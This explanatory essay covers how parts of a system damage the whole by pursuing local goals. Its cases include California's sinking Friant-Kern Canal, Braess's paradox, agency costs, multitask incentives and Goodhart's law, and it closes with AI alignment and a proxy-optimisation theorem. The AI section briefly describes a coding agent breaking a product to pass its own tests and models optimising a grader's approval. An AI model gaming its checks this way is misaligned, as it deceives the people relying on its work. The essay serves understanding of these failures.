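# How subsystems pursuing local goals damage the systems they depend on

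## Systems, subsystems and their goals

An economy consists of firms and households, a financial system of banks, and a body of cells. Each part has its own measure of success, such as a firm's profit, a bank's cash or the number of a cell's descendants, and that measure can rise while the larger system serves all its parts less well. Economists, biologists, engineers and lately AI researchers have studied how this happens, mostly under separate names, including suboptimisation, the tragedy of the commons, systemic risk and misalignment. It is puzzling when the part needs the system it is damaging.

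Farming in California's San Joaquin Valley is one such subsystem. The Friant-Kern Canal carries river water 152 miles south from Friant Dam to the Kern River and supplies about a million acres of farmland. It has no pumps, so the water has to run downhill. The federal government built the canal largely to reduce the valley's reliance on groundwater, the level of which had been falling since at least the 1920s. But growers kept pumping groundwater. A well keeps an orchard alive through a dry year, and until 2026 growers in some of the worst-hit areas did not have to tell the state how much they took, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For the first time, California growers have to say how much groundwater* (2026).

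The pumping damages the canal by making the land under it sink. The California Department of Water Resources' *San Joaquin Valley Conveyance Study* (2025) explains that fine-grained sediments compact permanently once the groundwater in them drops below a certain level, and the land above them sinks. This creates a low spot in a canal that runs on gravity, so its operators must send less water down it to keep the water from spilling over the banks. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Friant-Kern Canal Middle Reach Capacity Correction Project* gives the current capacity as 1,600 cubic feet per second, down from an original 4,000. In 2017 the lost capacity kept up to 300,000 acre-feet of water from users, roughly three fifths of what Los Angeles uses in a year. Farms that get less water from the canal pump more from their wells, so the land sinks further.

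Three of the canal's customers, all irrigation districts, made up most of the local agency responsible for restraining groundwater pumping. The Friant Water Authority, which runs the canal, blamed that agency's policies for a $90 million shortfall in the repair budget. KVPR's *Slew of lawsuits between Friant Water Authority and its own members settled* (2026) reports that the parties settled in March 2026 after two years of litigation, and that the cost of repairing a single ten-mile section stood at $326 million. That October, officials broke ground on a project to reduce pumping near the canal, according to McEwen's *Project to reduce groundwater pumping near Friant-Kern Canal* (2026).

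### The terms

Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, defines a system as a set of things connected so that they produce their own pattern of behaviour over time. A digestive tract is a system, unlike sand on a road, because removing part of it stops the rest from working. Identifying damage also requires a standard, so here a system means a set of interacting parts that people judge by some joint result, called the system goal. For the canal and the land around it, the goal might be a dependable supply of water to the farms and towns along the route.

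A subsystem is a part of a system that makes choices, or survives or disappears, according to its own measure, such as a grower's profit this season. That measure is its local goal. Where one system stops and another starts is partly up to the observer. Meadows points out that most boundaries exist in people's heads and that the right one depends on the question. An observer who draws the boundary around a single farm will leave out the sinking canal or treat it as a "side effect".

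An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. In the standard example, which Helbling (2017) uses in *Externalities*, a polluter considers only direct costs and profits and therefore produces too much.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 growers share a canal. Extra pumping earns a grower $10,000 a year but sinks the canal enough to cost $30,000 in lost deliveries, split evenly at $300 per grower. Whatever the others do, a grower who pumps more comes out $9,700 ahead. If all 100 therefore pump more, each gains $10,000 but loses $30,000, and ends up $20,000 worse off than if nobody had. This is a stable equilibrium because a grower who stops alone gives up $10,000 to save $300.

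Of the $30,000 in damage, $29,700 is an externality. According to Helbling, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm done to others. A grower facing a $29,700 tax would stop, because the local measure would then include the whole cost. Ronald Coase argued that the affected parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining instead, provided that property rights are clear, negotiation costs are low and nobody has hidden information. The San Joaquin Valley was far from meeting these conditions, with its unreported wells and lawsuits over who had agreed to pay what. California now plans to charge growers in the areas under state supervision $300 a well and $20 per acre-foot. The state intends these fees to cover the cost of its own oversight, and nobody has matched them to the damage, as Pigou's tax would require.

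### Three tests

Three questions separate the canal from other kinds of harm:

- Gain: does the part do better by its own measure?
- Damage: does the system get worse at its function?
- Dependence: does the part rely on that function?

A subsystem causes self-defeating harm when it gains by damaging a system it depends on, and the damage later harms the subsystem too. Without that dependence, the harm is an ordinary externality.

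Neighbours can get different answers. A grower in a district with canal water gains from pumping, harms the canal and needs it. But parts of the valley belong to no irrigation district and have no canal water at all. The Department of Water Resources calls them "white areas", and growers there live almost entirely off their wells. For them the sinking canal is somebody else's loss. (They do need the aquifer, so a boundary drawn around the aquifer would change the answer.)

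A factory that dumps its waste into a river saves money on disposal, but towns downstream lose their tourists. If the factory sells its goods elsewhere and takes no water from the river, this is an ordinary externality. If it draws its water from just below its own outflow, the dumping becomes self-defeating, though the managers would probably notice fairly soon. Harm tends to stop when it quickly affects those who cause it.

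A bank that sells assets in a hurry during a panic gets the cash it needs, but the sale pushes down the price of the same assets on other banks' books. Those banks sell too, and the market in which all of them have to sell and borrow seizes up. The first bank has gained by damaging a system it depends on, although it might have failed first if it had held back. A tumour also gains at the expense of a system it depends on. Its cells multiply and the organs around it lose function, while it lives off the blood supply of the body it is killing. No cell foresees any of this, which is a reason to be careful about what "gain" means.

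Depending on a system does little to stop a subsystem from damaging it. Each of the 100 growers could fully understand how pumping damages the canal and still pump, because 99% of the damage each one causes falls on other people. Delay weakens the restraint further, because the trees need water this August and the land sinks over years.

Meadows uses the term suboptimisation for cases where a subsystem's goals take priority at the whole system's expense. She considers too much central control just as damaging. If a brain controlled every cell so closely that the cells could no longer maintain themselves, the organism would die.

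### What it means to pursue a goal

Firms and cells cannot say what they want, at least not in the same sense that growers can, but it is hard to discuss either without saying that they pursue something. The word "pursue" covers at least three different processes.

The clearest way to have a goal is to choose it deliberately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. This definition fits a grower who decides to drill a deeper well. If groups can desire things, it also fits a board of directors that votes for a plan.

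Incentives can give people a goal they don't personally hold. A farm manager whose bonus depends on tonnage will pump groundwater to increase it, whatever his private views on groundwater, and if he quits, his successor will do the same under the same pay scheme. Meadows advises inferring a system's purpose from what it does and discounting what anyone announces. If a government says it cares about the environment but spends almost nothing on it, protecting the environment is not its purpose. This rule is good for spotting incentives, though it is somewhat unfair to governments that try and fail.

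Selection does not require desire or reward. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could drop the assumption that firms maximise profit and keep most of their predictions, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. Alchian's illustration is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one of the roads has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might credit them with foresight, but they were merely lucky. Similarly, plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

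A firm can survive for a long time by luck, so its long life is poor evidence that anybody in it knew what they were doing. Alchian illustrates this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that the argument needs more than survival, because something must also preserve and copy the successful behaviour, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. The objection seems right, and it means that a firm can be said to pursue profit "by selection" only where firms differ, some fail, and habits last.

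The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One can argue with a person who chooses, and whoever sets a bonus can change it, but the effects of selection are much harder to change by persuasion. The president of the Kings County Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that no crop was making money. In a year like that, a grower who gives up pumping as a matter of conscience may end up selling the farm to a neighbour who still pumps, in which case the pumping continues even though the grower was persuaded to stop.

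Biologists have long argued about whether it is legitimate to attribute goals in this way. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether such attributions state objective facts, betray an anthropomorphic bias or serve as a useful heuristic. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called the habit "agential thinking" in 2009, and Okasha uses the same term. According to the University of Bristol's summary of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the central case is treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, such as survival, and its traits as strategies for reaching it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that agential thinking works for things with unity of purpose, which organisms have far more readily than genes or groups do. The same caution applies to a company whose sales and safety departments pursue conflicting goals,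 where it may be better to treat the departments as the subsystems.

### Does a society have a goal?

A canal and a kidney have obvious functions, but a society's goals are harder to identify. Growers want water, households want wells that do not run dry, taxpayers want small repair bills, and nobody has ranked these wishes. Someone who says that pumping harms "the system" may only be saying that it harms the people whose side they are on. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem gives this objection formal support. It shows that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent social ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant alternatives and keeping any one person from dictating the result. Chin and colleagues accept talk of collective goals, but they list failure to agree on any goal among the ways a group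 can lose control. An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also questions the economic vocabulary, calling the theory behind externalities shakier than people generally recognise.

Much of this objection is correct, and the best reply is to drop the idea of a social goal and claim only that an outcome can be worse for every part, by that part's own measure, than another outcome they could have had. This can be true even if the parts agree on nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes, judged by the players' own preferences, that none of them may have intended. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet, as Brilliant's *Nash Equilibrium* notes, both do better if neither confesses than if both do.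 The 100 growers are in the same position. Each is $20,000 poorer, and we can calculate that loss without a theory of the common good.

This minimal standard is seldom met, because it requires that no one come out ahead. Some people do come out ahead from real pumping, probably including some growers in the white areas. The standard works best when the damage is so large that hardly anyone's private gain could make up for it.

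In cases short of that, we can only make a conditional claim that specifies the function, who relies on it, and who gained. For example, pumping has cut the canal's capacity by more than half in places. Whether that is a loss to society depends on how much weight we give to the people at the far end of the canal, and engineering measurements cannot determine that weight.

### Language models, agents and alignment

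A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it might run a program or send an email, read the output or reply, and then choose its next step.

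Alignment means making what an AI system pursues match what people intend it to pursue. Chin and colleagues cite the book *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the central challenge of advanced AI is to ensure that machine objectives agree with human values. Misalignment is a lasting difference between those objectives and values. "Pursues" is again a loose word, and selection is probably the closest description of what happens in training. Developers choose a score, and the training process keeps changes to the model that raise it.

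Chin and colleagues also use "alignment" in a wider sense that covers farms and firms as well as software. A subsystem's goals have to fit those of the system above it (vertical alignment) and those of the subsystems beside it (horizontal alignment). A coding agent is vertically misaligned if it breaks the product to pass its own tests. Two agents that keep overwriting each other's files are horizontally misaligned, even if each follows its instructions exactly.

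## Suboptimisation: best for each part, worse for the whole

Two departments of a firm can each do their job well and still cost the firm money. In the early 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote about this as "sub-optimisation". Their field, operations research, uses scientific methods to choose between different means to an end. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that researchers usually adopted the first plausible measure of success that came to mind, and that if they used the wrong measure, they would answer the wrong question.

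*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) developed Hitch's point and used the term suboptimisation neutrally, for any choice that a level of administration below the top makes from a narrow list of options. Every large organisation works this way, since no head office can weigh every possible use of every dollar against every other. Individuals do it too, when they set a clothing budget and later choose a pair of shoes without reconsidering their rent.

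McKean's main example is a machinery firm that delivers parts to its customers. The delivery department picks whatever is cheapest for itself. But a fleet of trucks might give the firm more freedom in where it puts its factories, and the firm could advertise on the sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rail costs $200,000 a year, trucks cost $220,000, and trucks would save the production department $50,000. The delivery department chooses rail and saves $20,000, but the firm ends up $30,000 worse off than with trucks. McKean likened this externality inside a single firm to a factory that burns soft coal and ignores the neighbours' laundry bills.

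Later writers used the word to name a fault. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Suboptimization* records the engineer Robert Machol's 1965 principle that optimising each subsystem independently will not generally produce the best system, and that improving one subsystem may make the whole worse. Meadows also uses the word critically. The word still has a neutral sense too. According to a definition from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which Principia Cybernetica Web also reproduces, analysts must always suboptimise, as when they plan a city's streetcars without its buses. Since everyone optimises parts, it is important to know when doing so harms the whole.

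### When separate optimisation is safe

Suppose a system has n parts. Part 1 makes a choice x₁ and gets a local result u₁, part 2 makes a choice x₂ and gets u₂, and so on. Separate optimisation is safe if the system's result W is the sum

W = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

and the parts can choose independently. Each term depends on one part's choice alone, so a part that raises its own result raises W by the same amount and disturbs nobody. W reaches its maximum exactly when every term does.

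A shared budget complicates this only a little. Danskin (1966), in *On Suboptimization*, notes that a planner can solve each part separately for every possible split of the budget, but must then choose the best split. Danskin also found an exception in problems where an opponent sees the plan and responds. In one example, the best overall plan leaves one option unfunded, yet a planner who considers only that option and one other, with the same combined budget, funds both. The opponent can shift effort between the parts, so they affect each other even if nothing else connects them.

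The best choices for each part also fail to add up to the best result for the whole when one part's choice affects another's result. The 100 growers on the canal are a mild case because each one's pumping costs the others the same amount whatever anyone else does. A fixed charge like Pigou's tax is therefore enough to make each grower's private calculation match what is best for the whole group. A $50,000 credit would do the same for McKean's trucks.

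The problem is harder when the effect of one part's choice depends on what the others choose, because no one can then work out the right choice, or the right charge, for one part without knowing what the rest are doing. Wolves that hunt together can kill a moose that no single wolf could, so the value of one more hunter depends on how many have already joined in. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The problem of suboptimization* points out that each wolf does best by letting the others hunt and then turning up to eat, and that a pack in which every wolf did this would starve.

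### Braess's paradox

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow every driver down, because drivers affect one another through congestion. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) gives an example in which 4,000 drivers travel from A to B each morning, through either town C or town D. The stretches from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes (cars/100) minutes. The stretches from C to B and from A to D are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many cars use it.

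The drivers split evenly. With 2,000 cars on each route, a trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and a driver who switches only makes the other route slightly slower. Now the authorities open a link between C and D that takes no time to cross. A driver can use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones, and the first to do so gets to work in about 40 minutes.

Everyone follows, because a narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, and a wide one always takes 45. But with everyone on both narrow stretches, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a lone driver who returns to an old route does no better, because that trip takes 85 minutes. The free improvement adds 15 minutes a day to each of the 4,000 drivers' travel, so the outcome is worse for every part by that part's own measure.

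The link is not useless. A traffic controller who could assign routes would send a few hundred cars over it:

| Situation | Through C only | Through D only | Over the link | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | none | 65 min |
| Link open, drivers choose | none | none | 4,000 drivers, 80 min | 80 min |
| Link open, lowest total time | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min | 500 drivers, 45 min | 64.7 min |

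The best assignment is not an equilibrium, because the 3,500 drivers on the old routes can see a faster route. They don't count the delay they cause others. On a narrow stretch with x cars, one more car adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the other x trips, or x/100 minutes in all. When everyone uses the link, a driver who goes back to the route through C arrives five minutes later but saves the other drivers about 40 minutes in total. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes the general rule that drivers would settle into the best assignment if each one counted both the delay on a road and the extra delay that one more car causes there. A toll worth x/100 minutes on each narrow stretch would achieve this, and the new link would then shorten the average trip slightly.

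The effect also occurs without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device, built by Cohen and Horowitz, in which strings and springs hold up a heavy weight. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise.

### How bad it can get

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if the delay on every road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to traffic, drivers who each take their own fastest route spend at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total time. This holds for a road network of any size or shape. In the table the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. If the wide stretches took 40 minutes rather than 45, the link would raise trips from 60 minutes to 80, a ratio of exactly 4/3, so no lower limit can hold for all such networks.

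The proof builds up the traffic in two halves. Let C be the total time when drivers choose for themselves.

1. Halve the number of cars on every road. With linear delays, the full cost of adding a car to a half-empty road, including the delay to others, equals the plain travel time on that road when it carries its normal traffic. Drivers had already evened out those travel times, so the halved traffic is the best possible assignment for half as many drivers. Its total time is at least C/4, because there are half as many cars and each takes at least half as long.
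2. Add the other half of the drivers in any way at all. Each adds at least as much total time as a trip took when drivers chose for themselves, so together they add at least C/2.

The best assignment therefore takes at least three quarters of C, and C is at most 4/3 of the best.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, called the finding a welcome surprise. It depends on travel time rising in a straight line with traffic. Suppose there are two roads, and the first always takes an hour. The time on the second is an hour multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, so it takes an hour when everybody is on it and much less when traffic thins. Drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and all spend an hour. If 21% of them took the first road, the other 79% would arrive in about five and a half minutes. The average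 would fall to 17 minutes and nobody would be worse off, but each of the 21% could save most of an hour by switching back. With steeper curves, the ratio of the average time when drivers choose for themselves to the best possible average grows without limit.

Even then, Roughgarden and Tardos found that uncoordinated drivers never spend more total time than twice as many perfectly coordinated drivers would. They also noted that congestion does no damage of this kind when delay on every road is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part, because the routes drivers choose for themselves are then already the best ones. Interaction between parts is therefore necessary for suboptimisation but does not guarantee it.

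The model assumes that each driver makes up a negligible share of the traffic, knows the travel times and has settled into a routine. It therefore fits commuters better than holiday drivers.

### Fixing one thing at a time

Braess's link is an improvement that backfires because another defect remains, the delay that drivers cause others but don't count. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this point, the theory of the second best. An economy must meet several conditions at once to be efficient. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, if an economy violates two or more of these conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might.

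In another example with invented numbers, a monopolist's factory pollutes. Each unit costs $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage that the firm ignores. Buyers will pay $99 for the first unit, $98 for the next and so on, so selling Q units requires a price of 100 − Q dollars. The monopolist makes only 40 units to keep the price up. Buyers and the firm together gain $2,400, and the pollution does $1,600 of damage, so society gains $800 overall.

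A competition authority breaks up the firm. The price falls to $20 and output doubles to 80 units. Buyers gain $3,200, but the pollution also costs $3,200, so the net benefit is zero. If instead the environment ministry acts alone and charges the monopolist $40 a unit for the damage, output drops to 20 units, which is too low, and the net benefit falls to $600. In each case, the agency corrects a real fault but leaves society worse off. Had they acted together, output would have stayed at 40 units and the net benefit at $800. In this example, the monopolist's high price happened to reduce output by exactly as much as the pollution warranted, which can't be relied on in real industries.

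Economists disagree about how much this should worry anybody. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when perfection is out of reach, meeting the efficiency conditions one at a time is still the best policy in a wide range of circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replied that the effect of any single change depends on its context. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, had already rejected general rules for piecemeal improvement and recommended that practical advisers adopt narrower objectives than the welfare of the whole community. That is advice to suboptimise knowingly, in McKean's neutral sense of the word. Lipsey seems right that no rule works everywhere, but the theory of second best establishes only that a local repair can do harm, not how often it does. According to *Theory of Second Best*, that depends on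 the whole structure of the economy and on how far the distortions connect with the rest of it.

### The case for leaving the parts alone

Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, separate optimisation works even among people who constantly affect one another. Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market reaches a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (Marshall, 1953) connected Hitch's rule for allocating scarce resources to Kenneth Arrow's work on this theorem, so the link dates from the beginning of the literature on suboptimisation.

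To prove this, suppose some other arrangement of the same resources made one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, that person could not have afforded the better bundle of goods, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their current one, or they too would have bought something better. The new arrangement would then cost more in total than the economy's goods are worth. Firms could not have made up the difference, because each already earns as much as it can at those prices, so no such arrangement exists.

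The theorem assumes that people and firms take prices as given, which a monopolist does not. It also assumes that they know what they are buying and always want a little more of something. Most importantly here, it assumes that everything that affects them has a price. A bakery that buys a sack of flour pays roughly what the flour is worth to the next buyer, so its accounts already include the cost it imposes on others, but a grower who sinks the canal pays nobody for the damage. The theorem also does not cover fairness, since a market in which one person owns nearly everything can satisfy it.

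Organisations can imitate this by charging their own departments. McKean describes how the US Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that used to get them free, so that the units would notice what these things cost. McKean argues that soldiers who buy their own clothes from an allowance will look after them, as the Defense Department would like, but that soldiers who had to buy hand grenades from the same allowance might buy too few. Dantzig and Wolfe's *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* turns a similar idea into a method of calculation. Each part optimises separately for an objective set by a coordinating program and sends back its best plan. The program then revises the objectives to fit the whole, and the process repeats.

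Most of the time nobody needs to adjust anything, because most things barely affect each other. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a perfectly insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the room next door, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it responds to the others only in aggregate.

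Simon thought that such systems were common, and he explained why. A watchmaker who builds a 1,000-part watch in stable blocks of ten loses little work when the phone rings, while a rival whose unfinished watches fall apart has to start again. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, the rival takes about 4,000 times as long. Complex things have therefore probably grown out of parts that hold together on their own. Separate parts also make improvement far easier. A thief trying to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, would need about fifty billion billion attempts by trial and error. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500.

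This explains why a firm can usually reorganise its mailroom without consulting its chemists. Interactions between parts do serious harm only when they are strong and the parts don't take them into account, as drivers would with the right tolls. But an interaction can look weak between any two parts and still be strong in total. A driver on a crowded stretch delays each fellow commuter by six tenths of a second, and a grower costs each neighbour $300 a year. Neither effect is large enough for any two people to negotiate or sue over, but the combined effect does damage. In Simon's building, the aggregate effects are also the slow ones, and a shared stock can similarly run down for years before anyone feels it.

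Subsystems that were nearly independent can also become more dependent on each other. *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies non-linear effects as a problem for near-decomposability, and a busy road illustrates why. Meadows observes that extra cars hardly change the speed of traffic over a wide range, until a few more bring it to a halt. Drivers who could safely ignore each other at six in the morning can't do so at eight. Dependence can also grow more slowly. Meadows notes that national energy systems were once almost entirely separate, and that people who still thought of them that way were shocked to find how much they depended on decisions halfway around the world.

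## Principal-agent failures and overspecified goals

Head office could get McKean's delivery department to choose trucks by giving it a $50,000 credit, but only if head office knows that trucks save the production department that much. The employees who know this are in the departments, and they may benefit from keeping it to themselves. This is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate (the agent) to do what the person delegating (the principal) wants when the agent has different goals and private information. In most of this literature, the agent is a person, not software.

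The problem arises only when the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. An agent who wants exactly what the principal wants can work unwatched, and a principal who sees everything a selfish agent does can pay for the right actions. The canal case also differs because nobody told the growers to sink it. Agents often get their local goal from the principal, as a bonus or a target, so the people who run a system may themselves set the measure that leads agents to damage it.

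### Agency costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. It opens with Adam Smith's complaint that company directors will not watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

The principal pays for monitoring, which includes budgets and rules as well as inspections. The agent may pay for bonding, meaning guarantees of good behaviour. Some loss usually remains even then, which Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of all three.

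Suppose a restaurant owner hires a manager whose careless buying and free meals for friends cost $60,000 a year. A part-time bookkeeper costs $15,000, and the manager spends $5,000 on insurance that compensates the owner for theft. Together these cut the loss to $20,000, bringing total agency costs to $40,000. A second bookkeeper would cost another $15,000 and save only $8,000, so the owner is better off accepting the remaining loss. The loss could therefore continue for years without anyone having made a mistake.

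Jensen and Meckling found the same problem at every level of firms, universities and government bodies, and in co-authoring their own paper.

### Two tasks and one measure

The restaurant manager does too little and takes too much, but an agent can also destroy value while working harder than before, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier theory held that paying for results encourages effort but exposes the worker to luck. This theory had trouble explaining why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a long shift from models of pay alone to models in which employees have several tasks and firms also steer them by other means.

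Suppose a technician spends x hours a day answering calls from customers and y hours repairing the faults they report. The service is worth x times y, because calls help nobody if no repairs follow, and without calls the technician would repair the wrong machines. The company can count calls but cannot judge repairs. The technician likes to work ten hours a day and dislikes working more or less than that.

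On a fixed wage, the technician works ten hours and doesn't mind how they are split between repairs and calls. The manager asks for five hours of each, and the service is worth 25. The company then adds a bonus of $4 for each hour of calls. Moving an hour from repairs to calls earns the technician $4 with no extra discomfort, so the technician spends every hour on calls. The technician also works longer. If a day of t hours causes (t − 10)² dollars' worth of discomfort, extra work causes discomfort at a rate of 2(t − 10) dollars an hour, which reaches $4 at t = 12. The company gets twelve hours of calls and no repairs, and the service is worth nothing.

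A smaller bonus is no safer, because even one cent an hour gives the technician a reason to move every hour to calls, while barely increasing how long they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk, when the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same attention, as in this case.

Most jobs are less extreme. A technician who takes some pride in repairs will give up only part of them for a bonus. Say that an hour of calls is worth v to the company, an hour of repairs is worth w, and each extra hour of calls displaces s hours of repairs. One more hour of calls then brings a net gain of v − sw. The technician adds hours of calls until the trouble of another one equals the bonus, so the company should set

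bonus = v − sw

If an hour of calls and an hour of repairs are each worth $10 and s is 0.7, the best bonus is $3. If an hour of repairs is worth $20 instead, the formula gives −$4, and the company would do better to charge technicians for time on the phone. If calls make repairs easier, s is negative and the bonus should exceed $10. Errors in the count reduce the best bonus further when workers dislike risk, because the company has to compensate them for unpredictable pay.

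Besides adjusting pay, employers can regroup tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another. If two technicians on fixed wages each split their day evenly, together they supply ten hours of calls and ten of repairs, and the service is worth 10 × 10 = 100. If one only answers calls, with the $4 bonus, and the other only does repairs on a fixed wage, they supply 12 hours of calls and ten of repairs, and the service is worth 12 × 10 = 120.

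Some evidence from real contracts fits the model. Commercial construction contracts often reward builders for finishing on time, but home renovation contracts seldom do, although delays are common and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to commercial buyers' ability to check quality, which leaves their builders less to gain by rushing. They also cite studies of American electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent agents. These patterns have other possible explanations. For example, homeowners often change their plans during the work, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

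### Overspecification

The bonus for calls would fail even if the company counted every call perfectly, because it rewards calls rather than the working machines the company wanted. This is overspecification, which means replacing a broad system goal with a target that is narrower and more exact than the purpose warrants.

Exactness by itself does no harm. A hospital is right to require surgeons to count their instruments before closing a patient. A useful test is whether the principal would be content if the agent hit the target in the easiest way available. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Replacing one narrow target with another may not help. In a story that is probably apocryphal, a Soviet factory with a quota for the number of nails made millions of flimsy ones, and when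 the planners switched the quota to weight, it made a single enormous nail.

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute in London, gave the opposite advice for designing workplaces, a rule of "minimal critical specification". STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains that designers should identify only what is absolutely essential, which leaves options open for future job-holders and unforeseen events. Managers often take this to mean that they should set a group clear objectives and let it choose the methods. But the objectives can still be overspecified, as they are for typists who have a keystroke target and can type whatever they like, so the rule has to apply to objectives too.

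Leaving a goal open also causes problems, since a contract that asks for "good service" is hard to enforce. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every situation, and most are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything or afford to write it down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the same is true of the rewards that developers specify for AI systems. On this view, developers should design for some permanent divergence between the reward and what people want, rather than treat it as a drafting error they can correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also traces the reward problem back to Holmstrom and Milgrom's models. The problem takes a new form in trained AI models that pursue their grader's approval.

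### Noise and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Some proxies are merely noisy. If a machine loses one call in ten at random, a technician's count will be wrong on most days, but the errors will average out over a year, and the technician can't raise the count by influencing which calls the machine loses. More data corrects for noise but doesn't fix an overspecified target, because even a perfect count of calls leaves out repairs.

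Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a proxy once people have a reason to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and it is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose three technicians on fixed wages prefer to work 8, 10 and 12 hours and divide their time evenly. They spend 4, 5 and 6 hours on calls, and their service is worth 16, 25 and 36, so a manager could rank them correctly from the phone records alone. With the $4 bonus, they spend 10, 12 and 14 hours on calls and their service is worth nothing. The records are as accurate as before, but hours on calls no longer indicate the value of the service. An overspecified target would not have affected the ranking if the technicians had no reason to pursue it.

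*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty scheme in Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats, then switched to paying one cent per tail when the corpses became a nuisance. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, which people may have spared so that they could breed. Some residents had also begun to farm rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged.

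### The proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when the pursuit of an incomplete goal is certain to end badly. They call the principal a human and the agent a robot, but the mathematics covers any agent. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any one is always better.
- Resources are limited. A state of the world is feasible only if its cost stays within a budget, and raising any attribute costs more.
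- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's proxy counts fewer than L of the attributes, and more of each of those is always better.
- The robot changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

The first result is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

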